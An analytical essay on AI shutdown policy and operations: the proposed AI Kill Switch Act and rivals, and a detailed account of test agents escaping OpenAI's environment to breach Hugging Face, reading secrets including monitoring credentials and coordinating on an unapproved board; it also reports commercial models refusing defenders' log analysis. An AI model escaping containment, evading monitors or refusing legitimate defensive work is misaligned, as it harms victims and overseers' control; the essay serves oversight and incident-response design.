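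Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should restrict infrastructure only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the restrictions would cause. By that rule, they should not keep a country's networks down just because one weak copy might remain on a home computer. They would have to lift the restrictions while still unsure whether any copies remain, then keep enough people searching to remove copies faster than they spread.

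## The dispute over a government-ordered kill switch

An operator that can shut down the copies of its AI system may still choose not to. In June the US government overrode Anthropic's judgement with an export control order, and several members of Congress have since proposed laws specifically for AI shutdowns. Some of these laws would let officials order a shutdown. Supporters want someone outside the company to have the final say. Opponents think attackers and politicians would exploit this power, and that even a well-meant order could halt services people depend on.

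People use "kill switch" for two proposals. One would require companies to keep a working way to stop their models, and the other would let officials order companies to use it. A law can impose the requirement without giving officials that power, and most of the serious objections are to the power.

### The case for a public power

A company that stops its model pays nearly all the cost of stopping, but it may pay only a small part of the damage if it keeps the model running. Suppose a halt would cost $100 million, and without one there is a 5% chance of $10 billion in damage, a tenth of which the company would have to pay. The expected damage is $500 million, so the halt is worthwhile. But the company's expected loss is only $50 million, which gives its managers a financial reason to keep the model running. Real managers also care about their reputations and about other people, so the gap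 is probably smaller, but I don't expect it to disappear.

A government order helps when a company is unwilling to shut down its systems or slow to decide. It helps much less when the company has lost control of them, because the engineers who can't log in are the same ones who would have to carry out the order. In that case, the duty to maintain a working shutdown mechanism matters more. In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group The Alliance for Secure AI, argues that no law currently guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful models. The same press release cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring that ability. The poll shows support for the duty, but not how many people want the government to order shutdowns.

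Supporters add that Congress didn't write the existing powers with AI in mind. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when officials may use it. The June order, for example, concerned users' nationality, although officials were worried about Fable 5's safeguards. People who fear abuse therefore have their own reason to want a statute, since it could limit something the government already does.

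### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a sponsor from each party, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. They introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

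These conditions would probably cover Anthropic and OpenAI, and a provider such as AWS could also qualify if it earned enough from the models it operates. They wouldn't cover many of the copies that are hardest to stop, because a developer that only publishes its weights for download doesn't run a hosted service, and a mid-sized licensee is unlikely to earn $500 million. The revenue test could also exclude new models. If "such technology" means a particular model, a new one has no revenue from the previous year, so Fable 5 would have been outside the law when Anthropic released it. The Department of Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

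Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules requiring companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's computation, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Suspending a pattern of use is the kind of selective control that Anthropic lacked in June. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill sets no limit on how long a stop can take and doesn't require drills, although the department's rules might.

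Officials could order a company to act only after a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- The system, or someone else, sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
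- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm its compliance, which the department then checks. The Secretary must also report the order to Congress.

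A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and if the Secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. No judge would have to approve the order beforehand, and it would have no expiry date.

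Companies that broke the law would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger penalty would far exceed the daily revenue of a company that only just met the revenue test, which is about $1.4 million on $500 million a year. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the penalty than by complying. The government could also ask a federal court to intervene, which would probably matter more to a company of that size.

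According to Lieu's office, the bill addresses the problems behind both the June withdrawal and the Hugging Face breach. I think its emergency power fits neither case well. None of the four triggers covers weak safeguards, which were the complaint in June, unless serious harm follows. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that an agent attacking a real company is no longer in a test, but it would still have to show that the law covers an unreleased model.

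### Three alternatives

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models to have a kill switch but let the companies, rather than the government, decide when to use it. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass the bill on 16 September through a fast-track process that required every senator's consent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The cost and revenue tests in Lieu's bill answer most of this objection, though a very large medical software company that built its product on a frontier model might still be covered.

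Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would involve a judge before the government could block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes the decision as one for a judge in Washington, DC. Independent evaluators would examine the models and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

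Safety advocates reacted angrily. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is today. The draft sets a higher threshold for harm than Lieu's bill, but would let the government act before the harm occurred. A model that had hidden its actions from its monitors without hurting anyone would meet Lieu's test immediately, while under Anthropic's draft officials would still have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

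The British proposal is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government's original bill, from November 2025, extends cybersecurity rules to large data centres and lets ministers give directions to regulated companies on national security grounds. A shutdown power added to the bill could apply to whoever runs the machines, including machines rented by a licensee that the developer doesn't control. But using it to shut down a whole data centre would also affect users who have nothing to do with the AI system.

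The American proposals differ mainly in who decides and when a court becomes involved:

| Proposal | Who decides on a stop | What justifies it | Role of a court | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident has already occurred | Reviews the order afterwards | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgement | No government order to review | Paul blocked fast-track passage on 16 September |
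| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Decides beforehand | Anthropic promised revisions in October |

Lieu wants Congress to pass the House bill before the session ends in early January, after which supporters would have to reintroduce it. Their prospects may improve in the new Congress, since Democrats will control both chambers and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post in November. But *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened before the election to veto Democratic legislation. After the backlash, Anthropic promised to revise its draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

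### A switch worth stealing

Some opponents think a kill switch law is unnecessary. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and make themselves impossible to shut down, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. The June withdrawal supports his first claim. But if companies can already stop their models, requiring them to keep that ability should add little burden, and monitoring is of limited use unless somebody can act on what it finds.

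A more worrying objection is that a reliable way to stop a widely used model would be valuable to attackers. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) is an extreme version of this worry about unintended consequences. Attackers have misused official access before. In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped the phones of Greece's prime minister and about 100 other people through functions built into the network's equipment for lawful wiretaps. Forging an order may be easier than breaking in. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data the year before to hackers who posed as law enforcement officers and sent fake emergency requests. An AI company facing a penalty of $20 million a day would also have a reason to comply with an order before checking that it was genuine.

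The obvious American comparison is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while still letting the government listen. Each chip had its own key, split between two government agencies. With legal authorisation, investigators could obtain both parts and decrypt the calls. Critics objected that the stored keys would attract thieves and that foreign customers wouldn't want phones the US government could tap. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people bought the phones, and the plan had failed within a few years.

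I find the comparison with Clipper useful but weaker than it first looks. A thief with Clipper keys could have listened unnoticed for years, and the loss of secrecy couldn't be undone. A wrongful shutdown is obvious within minutes, and the operator can usually reverse it. Clipper also added an access route that the phone's owner didn't need, whereas every AI operator needs a way to stop its own model. Under Lieu's bill, the government sends an order and the company's staff carry it out, so the government holds no keys. A law that gave officials a direct connection to the company's machines would be much closer to Clipper and would deserve most of the same criticism.

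The comparison is stronger on how customers might respond. A foreign hospital or ministry may not want to depend on a model that one American official can switch off. If such customers move to downloadable models on their own hardware, the law will have increased the number of copies that nobody can stop centrally. Supporters can reply that the June order has already given foreign customers this worry, and that clear legal limits might reassure them. The reply is plausible, but it depends on customers believing that officials will respect the limits.

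### Political orders and honest mistakes

The president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security at any time. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, stresses that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Trump has described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). An administration that disliked a company could look for a covered incident. The fourth trigger would make one fairly easy to find, because it requires no minimum harm and AI agents often pursue goals that their operators didn't intend. For example, a coding agent that disables a failing test to finish its task might qualify.

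The proportionality requirement should prevent officials from shutting down a whole company over a coding agent, and a court could overturn such an order. But a threat alone may be enough, and a company that gives in privately has no order to appeal. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Lieu's text answers all three questions, though it is loose about when a shutdown is justified.

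Careful officials acting in good faith would also order shutdowns that later proved unnecessary. Let C be the cost of a halt, H the harm if the danger is real, and s the share of that harm the halt would prevent. A halt is worthwhile when the probability of real danger is above

p = C ÷ (H × s)

If a halt costs $500 million and would prevent all of a $50 billion disaster, ordering it is justified once the probability of the disaster reaches 1%. Officials who ordered a halt every time the probability reached exactly 1% would be right to do so, even though 99 out of 100 of their orders would be false alarms. If the halt would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to 2%.

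A high rate of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that officials are misusing the power, so real misuse is harder to spot. Frequent false alarms also give supporters of the kill switch a strong reason to make shutdowns cheaper. If customers could switch to a backup and this cut the cost C to $50 million, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, and officials could act much earlier.

### The CrowdStrike failure

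The best-known example of a single faulty command doing widespread damage is a routine update that the American security company CrowdStrike sent on 19 July 2024 to Windows computers running its software. The update made the software look for a 21st input when there were only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

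Withdrawing the update didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to go to them one by one and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike reported six days later that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and the insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

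Opponents of a kill switch can fairly draw two lessons from the CrowdStrike outage. A command that reaches everyone at once can cause damage before anyone notices a mistake, and less than 1% of computers can matter a great deal if airlines and hospitals own them. CrowdStrike responded by releasing updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first. An AI operator could similarly stop 1% of copies, wait five minutes and then stop the rest. This would catch some mistakes, but the delay might be too long in a fast-moving incident.

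The analogy fails in an important way, however, because CrowdStrike's mistake disabled its customers' own computers, while withdrawing an AI model leaves them working. The operator can also restore the model centrally, without sending out technicians, and customers may have a substitute, as Notion did in June. So I expect a mistaken shutdown lasting an hour to do far less damage than CrowdStrike's 78-minute mistake.

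A long shutdown could be worse than the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike wanted its customers back online as soon as possible, whereas a government may deliberately keep a model off. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. An agent that stops halfway through moving money or changing a patient's records may also leave errors that restarting the model doesn't fix. The damage will probably grow as more organisations rely on AI for work that their staff can no longer take over at short notice.

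### Design choices that would narrow the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about details that Congress could change. The easiest change would be to narrow the fourth trigger, for example by requiring serious harm or a credible prospect of it before officials could stop a whole model. Smaller incidents would justify only smaller measures, such as suspending one customer or disabling one tool. Lieu's bill already allows these smaller measures, but it lets the Secretary decide which response is proportionate.

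Requiring several people to approve an order would protect against both error and forgery. Suppose each official has a 90% chance of approving a justified order and a 10% chance of approving an unjustified one, independently of the others. If two officials must both agree, they approve only 1% of unjustified orders, but also only 81% of justified ones. If any two out of three are enough, they approve about 3% of unjustified orders and 97% of justified ones, which is better than a single official on both counts.

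All three officials named in Lieu's bill serve the same president, so making them vote would help against honest mistakes but not much against political pressure. At least one approver should come from outside the administration, and a judge is the natural choice. To guard against forged orders, the company should confirm every order through contacts agreed in advance, and its own staff should carry out the shutdown.

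A shutdown law could let an order take effect at once and lapse after a few days unless a judge extends it. American surveillance law has a similar rule, which lets the Attorney General authorise some emergency wiretaps immediately, provided that the government applies to a court within seven days. This would address supporters' objection that judges are slow. Delay matters because, at the spread rate of 0.1 per hour used earlier, a single copy would have more than 1,000 descendants after 72 hours. If such a rule had applied in June, the government would have had to explain its reasons to a judge within days, while the model stayed off.

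If a shutdown order lapses automatically, a dangerous model could come back because the government missed a deadline or the court needed more time. One answer is to let the judge extend the order briefly on thin evidence and require more evidence for each further extension. That would suit a model under its operator's control, which can stay off during the court case, but it would do little about copies already running elsewhere.

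## Would operators notice, decide and find every copy?

Before anyone can order a shutdown, somebody has to notice a problem, decide that it justifies a stop, and work out what to stop. In June, US government officials did most of this for Anthropic by raising the alarm, making the decision and naming the two models. OpenAI had no such help in July, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. Its job should have been easier, since the agents ran in its own research environment and it needed nobody's permission to stop them. Yet OpenAI took 22 days after its first security alert to begin permanently stopping the test, and ten more to find the last known running model from the family involved.

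### The warnings before the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to see what the models could do at their most capable. The two models that took part in the break-in were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and the research model did most of the damage.

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unapproved message board to communicate with other agents, and that agents were reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

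The first security alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool picked up suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the message board. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI had therefore noticed and located the problem but made the wrong decision about it. The company doesn't give the staff's reasons. They may have thought the test explained the activity, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

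The agents carried on, and late on 4 July they overloaded an internal software service until it failed. On 5 July responders found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, and by the end of 6 July they had blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents were on the public internet again.

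OpenAI had partly isolated the agents without halting the model. It restarted the tests with its new blocks in place but before it understood the incident, and the agents found other ways out. The people who decided when to restart lacked information that their colleagues already had. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it in June, but OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet see its significance.

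The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. OpenAI doesn't say whether that slowed its response, but a plan that assumed a full team at work would have been wrong each time.

### Hugging Face stops an attack from an unknown source

Hugging Face later published a timeline of the attack, and skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces extracts from it. The company says it recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Most of their actions achieved nothing, which made the successful ones harder to spot.

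Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the compromise. The company uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and the system connected several of them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises the company's later timeline. Several security tools had produced signals, but the alerts didn't get a high enough priority and nobody saw the whole picture while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the alerts late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

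The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face also closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.

Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agents they were or which model they used. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but these refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to the downloadable GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware and finished the analysis in hours. Hugging Face says this work would usually take days. An emergency plan should probably name a model that responders can run themselves. This is also an argument for downloadable weights, because nobody could withdraw the model from the defenders either.

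Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems, but the copies kept running at OpenAI, which didn't begin stopping the test until six days later. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### Finding the last copy

The alert that finally led to a full response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to stop the tool from detecting activity, but a slower response would have given them more time to try.

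In the first hours of 20 July, responders

- ended six pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) that the models had created;
- removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created;
- disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to pass messages.

Later that day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and, at first, denied outbound network access to every workload in that research environment. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, so they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which cites OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

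OpenAI had missed large-scale activity by the agents. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated their behaviour, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack.

After 20 July the task changed from stopping a test to stopping a model. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family and locked the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during training) from the same family. This checkpoint was receiving little traffic.

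As in June, the stop time depends on which warning starts the clock:

| Warning | Date | Until responders began stopping the test on 19 July | Until the last known checkpoint stopped on 29 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal team sees the message board | About 26 May | 54 days | 64 days |
| First security alert | 27 June | 22 days | 32 days |
| Responders find the compromised service | 5 July | 14 days | 24 days |
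| Final alert | 19 July | 5 h 34 min | 10 days |

After the final alert, OpenAI decided fairly quickly and spent most of the time finding the last checkpoint. If the response is counted from the June alert instead, the decision took up most of it. Either way, OpenAI spent far longer on human judgement and record-keeping than on the removals of 20 July, which took hours.

OpenAI doesn't connect the 29 July checkpoint with the attack, and the checkpoint may have done nothing wrong. But the company had wanted the whole model family shut down, and for six days its staff believed it had been. A system trying to avoid notice would also benefit from looking like a copy with little traffic.

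Optimists can reply that a research environment is a poor guide to a commercial service. Researchers save many checkpoints and run them informally, while a commercial service has customers, bills and a list of regions. OpenAI also says the monitoring and other safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged much of the agents' behaviour. This reply is reasonable for the copies that serve customers, but less reassuring about the company as a whole, because the newest and most capable models run in the research environment first.

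### How often people use a stop they have

On 27 June OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test and chose not to. Perez's study of AI incidents gives some idea of how common that is. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003 as of May 2026, before either of the summer's big cases. Perez developed his questions on 80 of the incidents, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the rest.

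The two models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements with rules he had fixed beforehand and decided some of the hardest cases himself. He dropped the incidents in which AI was incidental, and the other 1,213 divide as follows:

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
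| A stop was available but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible but nobody had the legal authority or duty | 506 |
| Nobody had built the technology for a stop | 126 |

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Perez concludes that institutions stop AI systems far more often than technical cut-offs do.

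The first two rows, which matter most for operators, cover 581 incidents in which a stop was available. Someone or something used it in about 41% of them. If that figure is roughly right, having a working switch is not enough, because it goes unused in most such incidents.

The 41% figure is rough. The two models agreed on whether a stop was possible in only 60% of incidents, and Perez says it is hard to tell an unused stop from a missing one. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases in which the models had agreed, and changed five. The coding rules also don't count withdrawing a product after the harm is complete as a stop, so some companies that acted promptly by ordinary standards are counted as not acting.

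The split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms. Perez classified them as a legal problem, reasoning that what was mainly missing was a duty and a remedy that worked across borders. Someone who thought the main obstacle was detecting such content would move many of these cases to the technical row.

His finding about agents also needs qualifying. In 30 of the 35 incidents where an autonomous system had no stop, the missing element was technical, but 15 of those 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. A car that can't recognise a lorry in time lacks a technical stop in a different sense from an agent in a data centre, whose operator can usually end the process. Systems that resisted being stopped appear only twice in the 1,213 incidents, so the study can't show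 how operators would cope with one.

Autonomous systems were stopped more often than simple tools, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%. People may be quicker to act when they can see a machine acting by itself. However, Perez warns that the models' judgements about autonomy were among their least reliable.

### A rehearsal of a wider emergency

OpenAI and Hugging Face were on good terms, but they still took a week after the attack ended to realize they were investigating the same incident. Officials in a larger emergency would face the same problem with less cooperation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which RAND researchers explored this problem.

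RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. About 50 people, including 17 current or former government officials, played the senior members of the US National Security Council. Each session lasted two hours. In the first half, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through computer systems around the world.

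The participants wanted to shut things down but lacked much of what they needed:

- **Attribution.** They would have confronted China if it had launched the attack and sought its help if a rogue AI had. They couldn't do both.
- **A list of what to disconnect.** They didn't know which infrastructure was most exposed, and fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors.
- **A targeted shutdown.** They doubted that the government could switch off selected systems, or even coordinate with the companies that ran them.
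- **A plan.** They thought the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for one.
- **Trusted communications.** One group pointed out that the agents might already have compromised the telephone and computer networks that responders would use to coordinate.

They did agree on some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

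These are participants' opinions from a scenario that RAND wrote to be very hard. The agents had already spread worldwide by the second half, so the exercise can't show whether an earlier response would have worked. Nobody tried to stop a real machine, either. But the participants' complaints about attribution and missing lists are easier to take seriously because they closely match what happened between OpenAI and Hugging Face a year later, in a far smaller incident.

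### A register of copies

To know what to stop, an operator needs two lists made in advance, one of stored weights and one of running copies.

For each stored set of weights, the register should record where it is, who can read it, and which earlier model it came from, because a fault may pass from one model to those derived from it. OpenAI also had to stop derivative models, and a register that listed them as unrelated products would not have shown the connection. For each running copy, the register should give the provider, region and account, the orchestrator that would restart it, the credentials it holds, and the person who can stop it at any hour. At least one up-to-date copy of the register should be kept outside the systems that the models can reach.

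Staff forget to update the register, so the operator also has to check it against evidence that doesn't depend on their memory. Cloud bills, records of chip use and network traffic show that something is running even if nobody registered it. An automatic comparison every hour or so would find most discrepancies while they were still harmless. It might well have found OpenAI's last checkpoint, since a model with few users still takes up memory on expensive chips.

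Comparing two lists also gives an estimate of how many copies appear on neither. Ecologists count wild animals in a similar way. If the first search finds n₁ copies, the second finds n₂, and m copies appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose the register lists 380 copies, a scan of the hardware finds 360, and 342 are on both lists. The estimated total is 380 × 360 ÷ 342 = 400. The two lists together contain 398 different copies, so about two are probably still missing. This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a copy more likely to be on the other. But official, busy copies tend to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither, which makes the true number of missing copies higher than the estimate. Copies that were actively hiding would raise it further, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

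A register shows where copies should be. To find out where else they might have gone, the operator needs a log of everyone who has read or copied the weights, with the time, account, amount of data and destination. The biggest models may occupy 5,000 gigabytes. Sending that much data takes a little over an hour at 10 gigabits per second, which is long enough for an alarm to interrupt the transfer. At 100 gigabits per second it takes under seven minutes, so the alarm would have to cut the connection automatically. The log must be stored where neither the models nor the people using them can edit it.

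After the July attack, OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. New keys protect the files the company still holds, but not a readable copy that has already left its systems. A good log can narrow the search for such a copy to a few accounts and destinations.

When a developer licenses its weights, its register does not cover the copies a licensee makes unless the contract requires the licensee to keep a register too. No one can keep a complete register of the copies of published weights.

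### Who may stop what

OpenAI now plans to define in advance who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart, and which kinds of behaviour require escalation. Someone has to settle these questions before an emergency, while there is still time to debate them.

A sensible arrangement would make tests easier to stop than to restart. Any responder on call could pause a test without asking a manager, and would not be punished if the pause proved unnecessary. Restarting would need approval from someone outside the project who had seen the full record of earlier warnings. A reviewer with that record might have asked on 7 July what the message board was for.

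The earlier formula for a worthwhile halt, p = C ÷ (H × s), shows why staff should pause an internal test even when a serious escape is unlikely. Suppose a day's pause costs $200,000, a serious escape would cause $100 million in damage, and the pause would prevent half of it. The pause is worthwhile once the chance of a serious escape exceeds $0.2 million ÷ ($100 million × 0.5), or 0.4%. Staff should let the test continue only if they are more than 99.6% sure that it is safe. Few people could have been that sure on 27 June, when agents were scanning the network and communicating in a way nobody had intended.

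OpenAI's new pause rule moves in this direction. The company is extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the test continued despite such uncertainty. If both steps take their full time, about an hour passes between the flag and the decision. On 19 July, the first stop came five and a half hours after the alert.

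OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. A page also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the agents. The June alert reached people, and they correctly understood that it came from ExploitGym. Under the new rule, they should have paused the test, since the scanning was real. But a tired responder might still call such an alert false because the test explained it. The rule would be safer if it stated that tracing an alert to a known test doesn't make it a false alarm.

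Too many alerts could also make the rule hard to follow. If 40 serious alerts arrive in a month and staff can clear 90% of them in time, they have to pause something four times, which is tolerable for research. If they can clear only half, they have to pause something 20 times, and colleagues with deadlines will press them to clear alerts faster. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, even four full pauses a month would be too many, so the rule would have to start with something smaller, such as suspending one agent or one tool.

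The rule also depends on somebody responding to the alert. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds within a short time. It is also building a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. That tool could have shortened both the search and the decision on 19 July.

### Drills and what they should measure

Operators who have never practised a shutdown plan are mostly guessing that it will work. Participants in the RAND sessions rehearsed the discussion but not the shutdown itself. In its published plan, OpenAI promises regular automated attacks on its own defences but does not mention practice shutdowns. Companies may hold such drills privately. Publishing the results would help, because outsiders now learn about response times mainly from emergencies, as reported by the company involved.

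Outsiders may also have to wait for a company's full account of an incident. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published 23 pages, while OpenAI's full report was still four weeks away (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides an outside check, based on six days of work by three researchers at OpenAI's offices, but it covers what the agents did rather than how quickly the company reacted.

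METR, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. If each record included the times of the first warning, the first alert a person read, the decision to stop and the shutdown of the last copy, researchers could see which stage usually takes longest. The July incident alone can't show this, because the answer depends on where you start counting.

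Drills would provide the rest of the evidence, because they can test cases that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The organisers could secretly start some harmless copies without registering them, a few on a second provider and a few with almost no traffic. They would then trigger an alert on an ordinary weekend and record how long the staff took to respond, decide and find each copy. The staff should actually stop the planted copies and a small share of the normal ones, since a drill on paper would miss a forgotten password or an orchestrator that restarts whatever they stop. The organisers would also need a complete list of the planted copies so they could stop any that the staff missed.

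If several operators repeatedly found every planted copy within an hour or two, the sceptics' case about record-keeping would be much weaker, at least for copies that operators or their providers run. If staff kept missing even a few, a faster shutdown command would do little to shorten the time it takes to stop the system. But small drills can't prove much. An operator that found all 20 planted copies could still be missing up to 14% of such copies, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it missed fewer than 1%, it would have to find 299 in a row.

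## How quickly does a stop command take effect inside a cloud?

In June, Fable 5 went from answering one customer's requests to refusing them within about a minute, but refusing requests is the easiest part of stopping a model. Ending every copy and cancelling the model's access to other systems takes several more commands, most of which go through the provider's control plane. These commands normally take effect within minutes but can take hours during an outage, even when nobody is trying to interfere.

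### The steps of a stop

A complete stop has six steps:

1. Block new requests. The operator sets the service to refuse every request for the model. The copies stay loaded and ready.
2. Set the orchestrator's desired number of copies to zero, and switch off any automatic rule that could raise it again.
3. End running jobs. Kubernetes normally gives a program 30 seconds to finish before forcing it to end, but engineers often allow longer for long tasks. They also need to delete queued and scheduled tasks, which would otherwise start when the service comes back.
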